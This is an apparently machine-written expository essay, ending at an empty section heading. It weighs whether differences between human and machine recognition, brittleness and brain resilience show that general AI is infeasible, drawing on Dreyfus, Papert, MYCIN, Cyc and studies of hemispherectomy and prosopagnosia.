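# Human and machine recognition compared, and whether the gap shows that general AI is infeasible

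## The argument and what its terms mean

General artificial intelligence (general AI, or AGI) is a machine able to learn and do the range of intellectual tasks that people can. People already disagreed about whether a machine could match human intelligence in the 19th century, when Charles Babbage was working out how to mechanise calculation. A common argument against general AI starts from recognition, which means assigning what one sees to a kind or an individual, such as "chair" or "my sister". Small children are good at recognition, but computers have a long record of failing at it. People who make this argument usually add that brains keep working after injury and that people manage in situations they have never met before, whereas programs tend to break when they are damaged or face something new. They conclude that general AI is infeasible.

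### How its proponents put it

Whitworth and Ryu (2012) made the comparison with children most plainly in *A Comparison of Human and Computer Information Processing*, an encyclopedia chapter first published in 2008. They pointed to a printed sheet of letter As that any small child could read but that was extremely difficult for computers. Programs of the time could not pick out known terrorists at airport check-ins, they wrote, because a hat or a change of lighting was enough to make them fail. They also counted speech recognition as a barrier, despite its 99% accuracy, because one wrong word in a hundred was still unacceptable. Their central question was how computers that still struggled with what a five-year-old can do would manage everything a child learns after five. If computing was heading in the wrong direction, they thought, one should ask whether even a thousand years would be enough,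 let alone fifty.

The economist Gary Smith brought brittleness into the argument, meaning abrupt failure on inputs slightly outside what a system was built or trained for. His 2021 Mind Matters essay, *Artificial Unintelligence*, describes tests on a crude drawing of a white wagon with "Red Devil" written on its side. One program was 98% certain that the drawing showed a business. Another answered "badminton racket". Smith then tried CLIP, an OpenAI program trained on pictures paired with text, which scores whatever labels a user proposes. He proposed "wagon", "sign", "badminton racket" and "goalposts", and "wagon" came last with 8%. When he respelled "goalposts" as two words, its score rose from 42% to 80%. "Wagon" scored 77% when he coloured the wagon red, but 7% when he gave it red and white stripes. Smith wrote that people would recognise even a wagon tied to a kangaroo's back, and that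 computers were a long way from that. His trials show that small changes could change the answer, but they don't give a failure rate, because there were only a handful, all on one drawing that he chose because earlier programs had failed on it.

A review in Prospect of three books on AI and the mind adds that small children can reliably identify cats or chairs without first seeing 10,000 of them. One of the books is *Rebooting AI*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who call the leading technique of the day "a kind of idiot savant, with miraculous perceptual abilities, but very little overall comprehension". Their diagnosis differs from Smith's because they accept that the machine perceives well and attribute its failures to a lack of common sense. For them, a puppy labelled "ostrich" is a symptom of that lack.

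A person who loses a good deal of brain tissue to a stroke may still talk and recognise relatives, though less well than before, while a conventional program with one wrong instruction may not run at all. The brain shows what engineers call graceful degradation, meaning that its function declines gradually as parts of it fail. In *A.I. Gone Awry*, a *Skeptic* magazine article from the mid-2000s, Kassan estimated that a program large enough to simulate a human brain would contain about 20 trillion errors. That many errors would be alarming only if software, unlike a brain, could not run with faults in it.

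Put together, the argument looks like this:

1. People, small children included, recognise things that computers get wrong, and they learn to do so from far fewer examples.
2. Brains go on working when parts of them are destroyed, and programs do not.
3. People cope with objects and situations unlike any they have met, and programs break on them.
4. So there is a large gap between human and machine intelligence.
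5. If there is such a gap, general AI is infeasible.
6. So general AI is infeasible.

The argument has two steps. Lines 1 to 4 amount to the claim that the gap exists. Experiments can settle that, though the answer may change from one decade to the next. (Roboticists know the pattern behind line 1 as Moravec's paradox, which holds that what a toddler does easily is often harder to program than what adults find difficult.) Line 5 is the claim that a gap of this kind implies that general AI is infeasible. That claim needs a separate justification, because no score on a recognition test, however bad, can establish it.

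Most of the writers above accept the gap but never quite assert line 5. Smith concludes only that even the most advanced programs of his day were not intelligent. Marcus and Davis want to repair the field, and the title of their book suggests they are hopeful about it. The gap can even serve as encouragement. Torkington (2016), in *Computers are often dumber than babies. Here's how that could change*, reported a talk by Tai Sing Lee of Carnegie Mellon University, whose small daughter had shouted "face" at a Picasso although she had never seen a face so distorted. Lee asked how that was possible because he wanted to build a computer that could do it.

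### Four senses of "infeasible"

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the looseness of its last word, which covers four claims of very different strength.

The strongest version is that general AI is impossible in principle, so that no machine of any kind could have it, whatever time, money and knowledge its builders had. Few people defend this on the strength of recognition tests. The closest view in the books that Prospect reviewed is that of the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who thinks machines built along the lines of current silicon chips can never become conscious, however much processing power they have. But Koch rules out only consciousness, and he holds that intelligence and consciousness are separable, so one can exist without the other.

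People who think general AI is impossible in practice accept that it is possible in principle but deny that anyone could ever gather the resources to build it. Kassan's article takes this position. He assumed that a simulation of the cerebral cortex would need one line of code for each connection between neurons, which makes a program about 25 million times the size of Microsoft Windows, and he put the probability of finishing such a project at "effectively zero". Claims of this sort depend on their assumptions. Kassan considered that the program might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data, but dismissed the distinction as unimportant. It turned out to matter a great deal, because people who build neural networks write a comparatively short program and leave the rest to training.

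General AI may also be impossible by one method, such as writing rules, but still possible by another. The best-known argument of this kind is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the programs of the 1960s. Whitworth and Ryu made a similar argument when they blamed the design of computer processing and explicitly ruled out a lack of processing capacity as the cause.

The weakest claim is that general AI is not achievable soon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Prospect also reviewed, called human-level intelligence "really, really far away". Whether she is right about that does not determine whether it will ever arrive.

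A proof that general AI is impossible in principle would also establish the other three claims, but none of those claims implies that it is impossible in principle. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one of the weaker claims as evidence for the strongest.

### Rules, networks and training

A rule-based program uses knowledge that people have written down as explicit symbols and if-then rules. To make such a program recognise Smith's wagon, a programmer might write a rule that if the picture contains a box with wheels and a handle sticking out of it, then the box is a wagon. The programmer then has to define a box, a wheel and a handle in rules that go down to the brightness of single pixels, and add more rules for wagons whose handle is out of view. The program has no other way to handle a case that the rules leave out.

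A neural network works differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry describes such networks as simplified models of the brain, composed of many units joined by connections, with a number called a weight for the strength of each connection. A single unit does very little. It takes in numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ, multiplies each by the weight on its connection, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes on

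output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where f is some simple function, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero. Designers arrange the units in layers, and "deep learning" refers to networks with many of them. In a network that classifies pictures, the first layer receives the pixels and the last has one unit for each label the program can give. The program turns the final scores into probabilities that add up to one and reports the highest. The kind most used for pictures in the 2010s, the convolutional network, applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image.

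Training sets the network's weights, which usually start out random. The training procedure feeds in a picture whose label is known, measures how far the output is from that label, and calculates for each weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with the next picture. After enough pictures, the network classifies most of them correctly, without anyone having written a rule about wagons. A trained network uses only its weights and does not look up stored pictures, so Smith was wrong to describe programs of this type as looking for matches "in their database", though his results do not depend on that description. The weights suit the pictures used in training. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when its kind was absent, or nearly absent, from the training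 data, and much of the dispute about novelty concerns such inputs.

The newest systems in these comparisons are multimodal models, which are large language models that also take images or video as input. A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In a common design, one part of the network converts the picture into a series of numbers, and the rest processes these alongside the user's question. The model answers in sentences, so it can reply that a drawing shows a toy wagon with a brand name on it, whereas an older classifier had to pick a label from a fixed list.

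### What makes a comparison fair

CLIP had to divide 100% among a fixed list of four labels that Smith proposed, while a person looking at the same drawing can say anything. This difference can make the comparison misleading. A system that fails a test may lack the ability, or the test may have kept it from showing the ability.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, took the terms "competence" and "performance" from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky had introduced them. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Firestone's examples come from research on children and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They have the knowledge, but poor control of their hands hides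 it. The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky is the opposite case. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him sign language, but he never acquired its syntax. Since his vocal tract could not explain this failure, the gap between chimpanzees and children looked more like a difference in competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to large language models.

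Firestone's advice was to impose human limits on machines, impose machine limits on people, or adapt the task to each. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) gave a longer, overlapping checklist in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. In practice, the advice comes down to a few questions to ask about any published gap.

One question is whether people and machines had the same pictures, viewing time and answer options. A difference in answer options alone can produce a gap. Some networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", but they have no way to answer "grey bars on a swirl". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the machine's labels, their choices agreed with the machine's more often than chance would predict. Viewing time is harder to equate, because a network that processes a picture in a single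 pass has no real counterpart to a half-second glance.

Testing people and machines on "the same pictures" is less simple than it sounds, as one reversal shows. In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. They found that recognition fell suddenly, with the share of people who recognised the object dropping by an average of 0.71 between one crop and a slightly smaller one. For machine vision programs tested on the same crops, the drop was only 0.14. Ullman's team concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the programs lacked.

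But those crops had been selected using people's responses, so they sat exactly where human recognition fails. Funke and colleagues reran the search with a network in the human role, shrinking each picture until the network's own probability for the right answer fell below one half. On the resulting crops, the network's drop was 0.99. Their definition of the drop was also stricter, because they compared each last recognisable crop with the best-recognised of its smaller versions, where Ullman's team had used the worst-recognised. They tested only one network, which was built to look only at small patches, so the result does not show that all networks behave this way. It does refute the claim that sudden collapse is peculiar to human vision. Firestone concedes that a smaller difference remains, which is that people and networks rely on different fragments of the picture.

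Firestone and Funke's team disagree on the check for prior experience. Their disagreement concerns a set of 23 simple visual puzzles, some of which ask whether two abstract shapes are the same. In 2018, Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on puzzles of this type, and all nine stayed at or near chance on the same-or-different ones. The best network learned nothing useful from a million examples of one problem that people grasp from six. Firestone considered whether eyesight, answer options or a task tailored to humans could explain the failure, found that none did, and judged the difference real. Funke and colleagues then reported that a larger standard network, ResNet-50, reached high accuracy on every puzzle after 28,000 training images, so the claim that such networks cannot learn the relation is false.

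The claim that networks learn the same-or-different task inefficiently has better support. With only 1,000 images, ResNet-50 still did worse on same-or-different than on puzzles about spatial arrangement, and Firestone, who knew of the result, classed it as brute force. Funke's team replied, in effect, that nobody knows how many examples a person would need, because everyone who tries the puzzles has had years of seeing. ResNet-50 had also been trained on labelled photographs, but that is a poor match for a childhood of visual experience. The comparison of six examples with 28,000 is accurate for the two learners as they arrive at the test, but it is a poor measure of data efficiency, meaning how much ability a learner gains from a given amount of experience, because it leaves out most of the human's experience.

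It also matters which humans took part. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) asks that such studies be as rigorous about humans as about machines. Without that rigour, researchers can fall into what *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring other creatures and machines against an inflated picture of human ability. Firestone gives the example of a published scale that ranks programs by how closely their behaviour and internal activity resemble those of humans. He points out that a small child would almost certainly get a low mark for behaviour on this scale, despite having a human brain.

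These checks do not always favour the machine. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) notes that researchers have begun to compare the error patterns of people and programs with similar overall accuracy, because equal scores can come from different abilities. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to tell pictures containing a closed outline from pictures in which the outline had a break. It got 99.95% right. People scored 88% on a slightly different version, in which they chose which of two pictures held the closed outline. When the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, which suggests that it had not learned to recognise closed outlines in general. People scored 91% when the lines were white instead of black.

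## Dreyfus, expert systems and the failures of rule-based programs

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, attacked rule-based programs when most AI researchers were writing them. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, recruited him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. RAND wanted him to evaluate its new AI programme, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

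In a hostile report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. He found that game playing, problem solving and translation had each produced impressive early results but little since. Pattern recognition had not had even early success. He thought this held back the other fields, because a chess player or a translator has to pick out what matters before acting on it.

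Recognition programs of the time could learn hand-printed letters in various sizes and orientations, and one transcribed hand-sent Morse code. Some shifted and resized the input to fit a stored template. Others looked for particular traits, which programmers had nearly always chosen. Dreyfus knew of one exception, a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated and adjusted its own traits, but he considered it unproven because it recognised only five letters. In hindsight, the program deserved more attention, since neural networks also learn their traits from examples.

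### Four human abilities

People, in Dreyfus's view, recognise things in a different way altogether. He named four abilities that he thought they rely on.

"Fringe consciousness" means being influenced by things one isn't attending to, like a ticking clock that one notices only when it stops. Dreyfus illustrated it with a chess player whose spoken thoughts Newell and Simon had recorded. The player first notices that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and only then works through moves and replies one at a time, which he called "counting out". Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had estimated that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, seemingly too few to check every piece against all its possible defenders. One could reply that the player did the checking unconsciously, but Dreyfus asked why, if his unconscious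 search was so fast and accurate, he didn't let it continue to the best move instead of stopping at the rook and laboriously counting out the rest.

Telling the essential from the accidental came up in work on logic puzzles, where the solver rewrites formulas using twelve rules. Some rules change a formula substantially, such as the one that turns "P or P" into "P". Others hardly alter it, such as the one that turns "P or Q" into "Q or P". Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted their program to plan ahead by ignoring the minor changes at first, so before it ran, they themselves classed eight rules as essential and four as inessential. Dreyfus objected that this sorting was the part that took insight, and that nobody had suggested how a machine might do it. He believed people also separate the essential from the accidental when they look at things. For example, a reader sees a badly printed letter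 as the ordinary letter with a break in it, and doesn't need a looser definition of the letter that allows for breaks.

Dreyfus illustrated "ambiguity tolerance" with an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher on machine translation. A child has been looking for his toy box, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." Every reader knows that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Grammar and a dictionary don't supply that knowledge. Dreyfus added that people also leave meanings vague when vagueness does no harm. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and "stand a mile away" when one scientist says it to another at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Both listeners end up in roughly the right place without working out an exact distance.

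Dreyfus called recognition that uses all of this at once "perspicuous grouping". He took the idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had pointed out that members of a family resemble one another in build, eye colour, gait or temperament without all sharing any one trait. Dreyfus argued that however long a programmer's list of traits was, one could invent another relative who looked like the rest without exactly matching anything on it. He thought people recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by its likeness to one they consider typical. They may fail to recognise a friend's eyes through a slit, because how the eyes look depends on the rest of the face. For contrast, he described patients with brain injuries who could identify a triangle only by counting its sides and reasoning that triangles have three. These patients recognised things much as a rule-based program does,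 and they could not cope with everyday life.

### Why he thought rules would not do

An optimist in 1965 could answer that programmers had simply not written enough rules yet. Dreyfus had three arguments against this.

One of Dreyfus's arguments concerned the number of facts that might matter. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, its jockey and its past races. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and such a fact occasionally decides the race. A program that examines every possibly relevant fact never finishes, while one that leaves some out will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Dreyfus thought people escape this dilemma because they keep such facts on the fringe of consciousness, where the facts can influence them without a search.

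He also argued that rules for picking out what is essential lead to a regress. A program that decides which features of a problem matter to another program needs its own distinction between essential and inessential features. That requires a further program, and so on, until a human being makes the distinction.

His remaining argument was that a rule-following program runs into circularity when it has to use context. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, whose meanings depend on that word. If a computer has to settle each word's meaning exactly before using it, it must settle every word before it can settle any.

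Dreyfus meant all this to show that certain tasks lie beyond digital computers, which work through discrete, explicit steps. He did not extend the claim to all machines. He accepted that the brain very probably obeys physics and chemistry, and inferred that engineers ought to be able to build a device like it. He also granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate such a device by solving the equations that describe it. In practice, he wrote, nobody knew the equations for the brain, and solving those for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long. So he thought general AI was possible in principle, impossible by explicit rules, and impossible in practice on the only computers anyone had. The last two claims are easy to confuse because in 1965, unlike later, programming a digital computer nearly always meant writing rules.

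Dreyfus expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He built his attack around four assumptions that he attributed to AI researchers: that the brain works like a set of digital switches, that the mind follows rules for handling bits of information, that people can put all knowledge into formal rules, and that the world consists of separate facts which a program could list. He countered these with the roles of the body, a person's situation and human needs.

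### Papert's reply and the chess game

By the time the book appeared, Dreyfus had lost a much-discussed game of chess. In his 1965 report he had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and had described how a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960. In 1967 Seymour Papert, a mathematician working on AI at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play against Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt. Mac Hack won easily. A computing newsletter printed the moves with only the quoted sentence from the report as comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had made no prediction.

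Dreyfus was right about the wording. But Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", pointed out that his defence weakened his larger argument. Dreyfus had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that AI was close to its limit. If Mac Hack, which played respectable tournament chess, counted as real progress, the failures of existing programs were a poor guide to where the limit lay. If it did not count, the limit lay above the ability of most people, and it was no longer clear what Dreyfus was denying.

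Much of the memo is abuse, but Papert's short counterexamples are good. He answered the argument about horse racing by observing that people at the races overlook allergies too. Papert used the term "superhuman human" fallacy for faulting a program because it sometimes misses what some intelligent person would have caught, a standard no person could meet. Later writers on fair comparison have warned against a similarly inflated picture of human ability.

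His reply to the circle of context was a pair of equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

A schoolchild can work out that x is 100 and y is 1 by using the two equations together, though neither is enough alone. By Dreyfus's reasoning, nobody could solve them, because one must know y to find x and x to find y. Papert accused Dreyfus of repeatedly taking his own inability to imagine a procedure as proof that none existed, and called this the "unthinkable fallacy".

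Dreyfus and Papert also disagreed about the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Dreyfus had written that a machine scanning the lines point by point would register them as equal. Papert replied that some existing programs made an error in the same direction as people do. To find a line, a program has to examine the area around it, and what is there can distort the result. Papert didn't claim that the programs and people erred for the same reason, since nobody had a satisfactory theory of the human illusion.

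Papert also distrusted Dreyfus's evidence about people, which came largely from published transcripts and from how perception feels. He noted that a clear blue sky looks continuous, although the retina is a mosaic of separate cells. The few studies of face recognition he knew of suggested that untrained people rely heavily on particular features, even if they feel they are taking in the whole face. He admitted that he didn't know this research well, and that programs for recognising faces were not yet good enough for practical uses such as identifying a wanted criminal. Those programs measured distances on a flat photograph, and he expected programs that took account of shading and depth to do better.

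These replies weaken Dreyfus's proofs more than his pessimism. Papert's equations show that a program can handle mutual dependence without looping endlessly, but nobody had written, or knew how to write, the equivalent for "The box was in the pen". Papert agreed that ambiguity was a serious practical problem, for speech and vision as well as for text, but he disagreed about the cause. He asked whether a program played bad chess because it was a computer or because it was an ignorant computer. He believed that intelligence comes from having a great deal of knowledge and ways of operating on it. On that view, an intelligent program would have to be very large, and the main obstacles were money and a shortage of talented people.

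### MYCIN and the cholera patient

Programmers soon began giving programs more knowledge by building expert systems, which are rule-based programs that hold specialists' knowledge of a narrow field. MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections.

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers originally intended. McCarthy was one of the founders of AI and did not oppose rules. He often found the systems' performance within their specialities very impressive, but they lacked knowledge that any ordinary person has.

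In his example, a user enters into MYCIN that a patient has *Vibrio cholerae*, the bacterium that causes cholera, in his intestines. MYCIN has rules that link bacteria to the drugs that kill them, and it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up, because cholera causes severe diarrhoea, which drains the body of fluid and has to be treated at once. MYCIN processes the case like any other, matching a drug to a bacterium, and its output contains no warning that anything is missing.

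The rules MYCIN applies here may all be correct, and the error lies in what they leave out. This makes the example a clearer case of brittleness than a misread drawing, where the right answer can be disputed. The example is constructed, not a record of harm to a patient. McCarthy expected a real doctor to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and to look elsewhere for how to treat it, so a brittle program could still be useful to a competent user. But he suspected that even this narrow job might require some common sense. A better MYCIN might need to infer that Dr Smith knows about cholera because he specialises in tropical medicine, or that a patient won't take a foul-tasting medicine until someone convinces him that it's necessary. Neither fact is about bacteria, and it's hard to see how a list of such facts could be completed.

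### Lenat's cure

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Texas. He aimed to write down what he called consensus knowledge, the things people know and assume everyone else knows. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the third edition of his book, Dreyfus (1992) gives some of Lenat's examples: George Bush, then the American president, wears underwear, and when he is in Washington, his left foot is in Washington too.

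Lenat blamed brittleness on short cuts taken by programmers. A program built from concepts chosen for a single task works quickly on that task but can't grow, because the concepts don't fit anything else. So Cyc would use general concepts such as time, space, cause, event and ownership, as well as specific facts, and would hold ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much knowledge as a typical expert system. A program could then fall back on general knowledge in cases outside its speciality, much as a doctor who has never seen cholera still knows that a badly dehydrated patient can't wait two weeks. Once Cyc held enough, it would learn the rest by reading. Lenat gave the project a 60 percent chance of success.

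Cyc was close to a direct test of Papert's diagnosis, and Dreyfus predicted that it would fail. His main objection was that it would have trouble finding the relevant facts. People who read "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it" know at once that she wanted the dog. If the second sentence is "She pressed her nose up against it", they know that "it" is the window. To get this right, Cyc would have to find a few relevant facts among millions, and Dreyfus argued that the search would take longer as it held more facts, whereas people who know a subject well find the relevant point faster. Lenat admitted that searches slow down as a program grows. His remedy was to add knowledge about which knowledge to use, but Dreyfus thought this only gave the program more to search.

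Papert had given part of an answer in 1968. A program doesn't have to read the whole telephone directory to find a number, because the names are in alphabetical order. But a program interpreting a sentence about Mary and a dog has no name to look up, so it has to discover which facts are relevant. Papert himself noted that mathematicians knew almost nothing about the fastest way to find the closest match to an item in a long list. Dreyfus had the stronger argument in this exchange, though he had shown only that the problem was hard.

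Cyc continued past its original ten-year plan without becoming a program that could educate itself from books. In the mid-1990s Lenat moved it to a company, Cycorp, where staff added to it for decades, until it held tens of millions of statements and rules. Customers used it for specialised work, but it never became general AI. Large language models, which acquired their knowledge from training on text, were the programs that learned to handle sentences like the one about Mary. Cyc's record is strong evidence against the method, because the project had a capable leader, a clear plan and far more time than he had asked for, though a single project can't prove that no hand-written collection of facts would ever be enough.

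Papert's position has held up better than Lenat's. Language models support Papert's view that a capable program needs an enormous amount of knowledge, but nobody managed to write that knowledge down by hand.

### Neural networks and the record of Dreyfus's claims

By 1992 many researchers had moved from written rules to neural networks, which learn from examples, and Dreyfus was delighted. Critics had long told him that intelligence must come from rules because nobody could think of another source. He and his brother had suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, but he now called that idea vague and unconvincing and considered neural networks a much better answer.

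Dreyfus asked whether the designers of neural networks were repeating the mistake of the 1960s by building their hopes on isolated successes that might not generalise. He did not conclude that networks would lead to general AI. He was also more careful about rules than he had been in 1965. He wrote that nobody had proved rule-based AI impossible, but that it had reached a dead end "for the time being at least" and there was no reason to expect that it would ever succeed.

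Between 1965 and 1992, Dreyfus's target changed from the digital computer to programs made of facts and rules. The neural networks he welcomed in 1992 mostly ran as simulations on ordinary digital computers, which he had earlier declared unsuitable. In 1965 he had considered only two ways of using a digital computer, writing explicit rules or solving equations describing a real brain, and had ruled out both. Training a simplified network was a third way. Frank Rosenblatt had been working on it since the late 1950s, as Dreyfus acknowledged in 1992, but the bibliography of the 1965 report doesn't include him.

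In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were impressed by how much Dreyfus got right in the report with no background in AI. The optimism of 1965 faded, ambiguity in language proved very hard for computers for the reasons he gave, and he was right that people recognise objects largely through unconscious processes. They thought his main fault was pushing sound criticisms too far, by inferring that progress was near its limit and failing to foresee that researchers would develop new methods.

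That verdict is fair, but the record varies by task. Dreyfus was right about rules for recognition, since nobody ever wrote a set that could identify everyday objects in ordinary photographs as well as people do. The same goes for language. Bar-Hillel had claimed that no imaginable program could work out which kind of pen the toy box was in. Current language models handle such sentences routinely, but without hand-written rules about boxes and pens.

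Dreyfus was wrong about what even rule-based programs could do in chess. He was right that Simon's ten-year forecast was far too short, since a computer took forty years to beat the world champion. But when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it relied mainly on brute-force search, examining some 200 million positions a second and using chess knowledge that people had largely put in by hand. Dreyfus had conceded that his objection to chess programs was only practical, because chess has a finite number of positions, but he underestimated how far faster hardware would go towards removing it.

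A later chess program, DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017), comes closer to Dreyfus's description of a human player. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network picks out promising moves, and a search then works through what might follow from them. This division resembles Dreyfus's distinction between zeroing in and counting out. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college in Indiana, argue that the network must have learned to tell essential features of a position from inessential ones because it plays so well. Strong play is only indirect evidence of what a network has learned, and the slides acknowledge that AlphaZero still examines several orders of magnitude more positions than a human expert. Even so, a digital computer was doing at least part of what Dreyfus had thought would need a different kind of machine.

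Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes how people have lately begun to cite Dreyfus again. Some of them treat his 1965 report as a forecast of today's difficulties, but its strongest arguments are about programs whose programmers must spell out everything in advance, and don't apply to a network that has learned from examples. Dreyfus also never held that all machines must fail. In a 1967 article that Papert quoted, he wrote that the brain is an information-processing device and plainly behaves intelligently, so he was not arguing that no computer could.

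## Damage to brains and damage to artificial networks

MYCIN was intact when it gave bad advice on cholera, and it failed because it lacked knowledge. Another part of the argument against general AI is that brains keep working after physical damage to some of their parts, while programs do not. This is partly true, but it ignores the differences between kinds of injury and between kinds of program.

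### Large and small injuries to the brain

The American psychologist Karl Lashley spent decades looking for the place where rats store what they learn. He taught rats to run a maze, cut out part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and counted their errors. In 1929 he reported that errors rose with the amount of cortex removed but depended little on its location. He called the effect of the amount "mass action" and the ability of one region to take over the function of another "equipotentiality".

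Critics objected that maze tests hide the effect of a wound's location. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch or the memory of its own turns, so it can lose one of these and still use the others, but a larger wound removes more of them. Lashley's own work on vision also suggested that location matters. Rats without the visual area of the cortex could no longer tell patterns apart, though a small remnant of that area was enough. Ability declined gradually with damage within a region, but one region could not always replace another.

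Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one of a child's cerebral hemispheres to stop severe epilepsy. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned the brains of six adults who had had this operation, a hemispherectomy, between the ages of three months and eleven years. The scans recorded which areas rise and fall in activity together while a person rests, but they didn't measure ability. The remaining hemisphere had the same networks as ordinary brains, with stronger connections between networks.

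The best evidence on recognition comes from Granovetter, Robert and colleagues, in *With Childhood Hemispherectomy, One Hemisphere Can Support* (2022). They remotely tested 40 hemispherectomy patients, while earlier studies rarely had more than a handful. Participants judged whether pairs of words or faces were the same or different. In most adults, the left hemisphere is more involved in recognising written words and the right in recognising faces. In Pitt Med's *Overheard*, an interview about the study, a member of the team explains that if the hemispheres came preprogrammed, children without a left hemisphere would never learn to read, and children without a right one would never learn to recognise faces. Neither happened. Whichever hemisphere they had lost, the patients' average accuracy was above 80%, about 10% below that of the controls, according to ZME Science's *As children these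 people literally lost half their brains*.

Those percentages understate the loss, because guessing gets half of all same-or-different questions right. If the controls scored about 90% and the patients about 80%, the patients had lost a quarter of the controls' advantage over guessing. Taub's *People missing half their brain still recognize words and faces study finds* quotes the researchers as calling the patients' performance "suboptimal relative to controls". The missing hemisphere had also been the source of the seizures and may have contributed little before the surgery.

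Much smaller injuries can remove one ability almost completely. In acquired prosopagnosia, a person loses the ability to recognise faces after brain damage. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* (Jansari, Miller and colleagues, 2015) describes a man who has extreme difficulty with familiar faces but recognises objects very well. He identifies upside-down faces as quickly and accurately as other people do, so poor eyesight can't explain his trouble. *Residual fMRI sensitivity for identity changes in acquired prosopagnosia* describes a 24-year-old university student who was relying on voices to recognise people a year after surgeons removed a small part of her right temporal lobe to treat epilepsy. On a standard memory test, she did badly with faces but not with words.

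These cases are hard to reconcile with equipotentiality. A child who loses the entire right hemisphere may match faces fairly well as an adult, while a woman who loses a small part of it in adulthood may fail to recognise people she knows. *Selective defects of face familiarity associated to a left temporo-occipital lesion* reports that most patients with acquired prosopagnosia have damage on both sides of the brain or on the right, and that three of the four known patients with damage only on the left were left-handed. But the side of the damage doesn't always predict the deficit. In *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions*, a study of stroke patients, six people had lost some ability to recognise words but not faces or objects. Three of them had damage only on the right, although word recognition is usually associated with the left. Their problems were milder than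 those of the three with damage on the left. Researchers still disagree about whether prosopagnosia affects only faces, according to Albonico and Barton's 2019 review, *Progress in perceptual research*.

### Age, speed and relearning

Neuroscientists generally think that children's brains reorganise more readily than adults' do, but children still lose some abilities after brain damage. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* examined people who had lost part of the visual recognition areas on one side in childhood. As a group, they had difficulty recognising faces and objects but not words. The proposed explanation is that both hemispheres normally process faces and objects, so damage to either one impairs recognition, whereas words depend mainly on one hemisphere.

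Adults sometimes do well too. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, scanned a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after a massive stroke led to a hemispherectomy. Like Kliemann's patients, he had stronger connections between networks than the controls did. He is only one patient, though, and he was studied partly because he had recovered well.

The speed of the damage also matters. In a 2007 review, Michel Desmurget, François Bonnetblanc and Hugues Duffau contrasted strokes with slow-growing brain tumours. A stroke kills tissue within hours and often leaves a lasting disability. A tumour that spreads through the same region over years may cause few obvious problems, and surgeons can sometimes remove the region with little permanent loss. This is probably because other areas have had time to take over its functions.

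Recovery after a stroke usually involves relearning, often with months of practice. Young children may instead be learning a skill for the first time. A girl who loses a hemisphere at three has not yet learned to read. She learns with the remaining hemisphere, so her reading doesn't show that a skill can survive the loss of half the tissue that held it. The nearest equivalent in a machine would be to train a smaller network from the start.

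### Ordinary code and distributed storage

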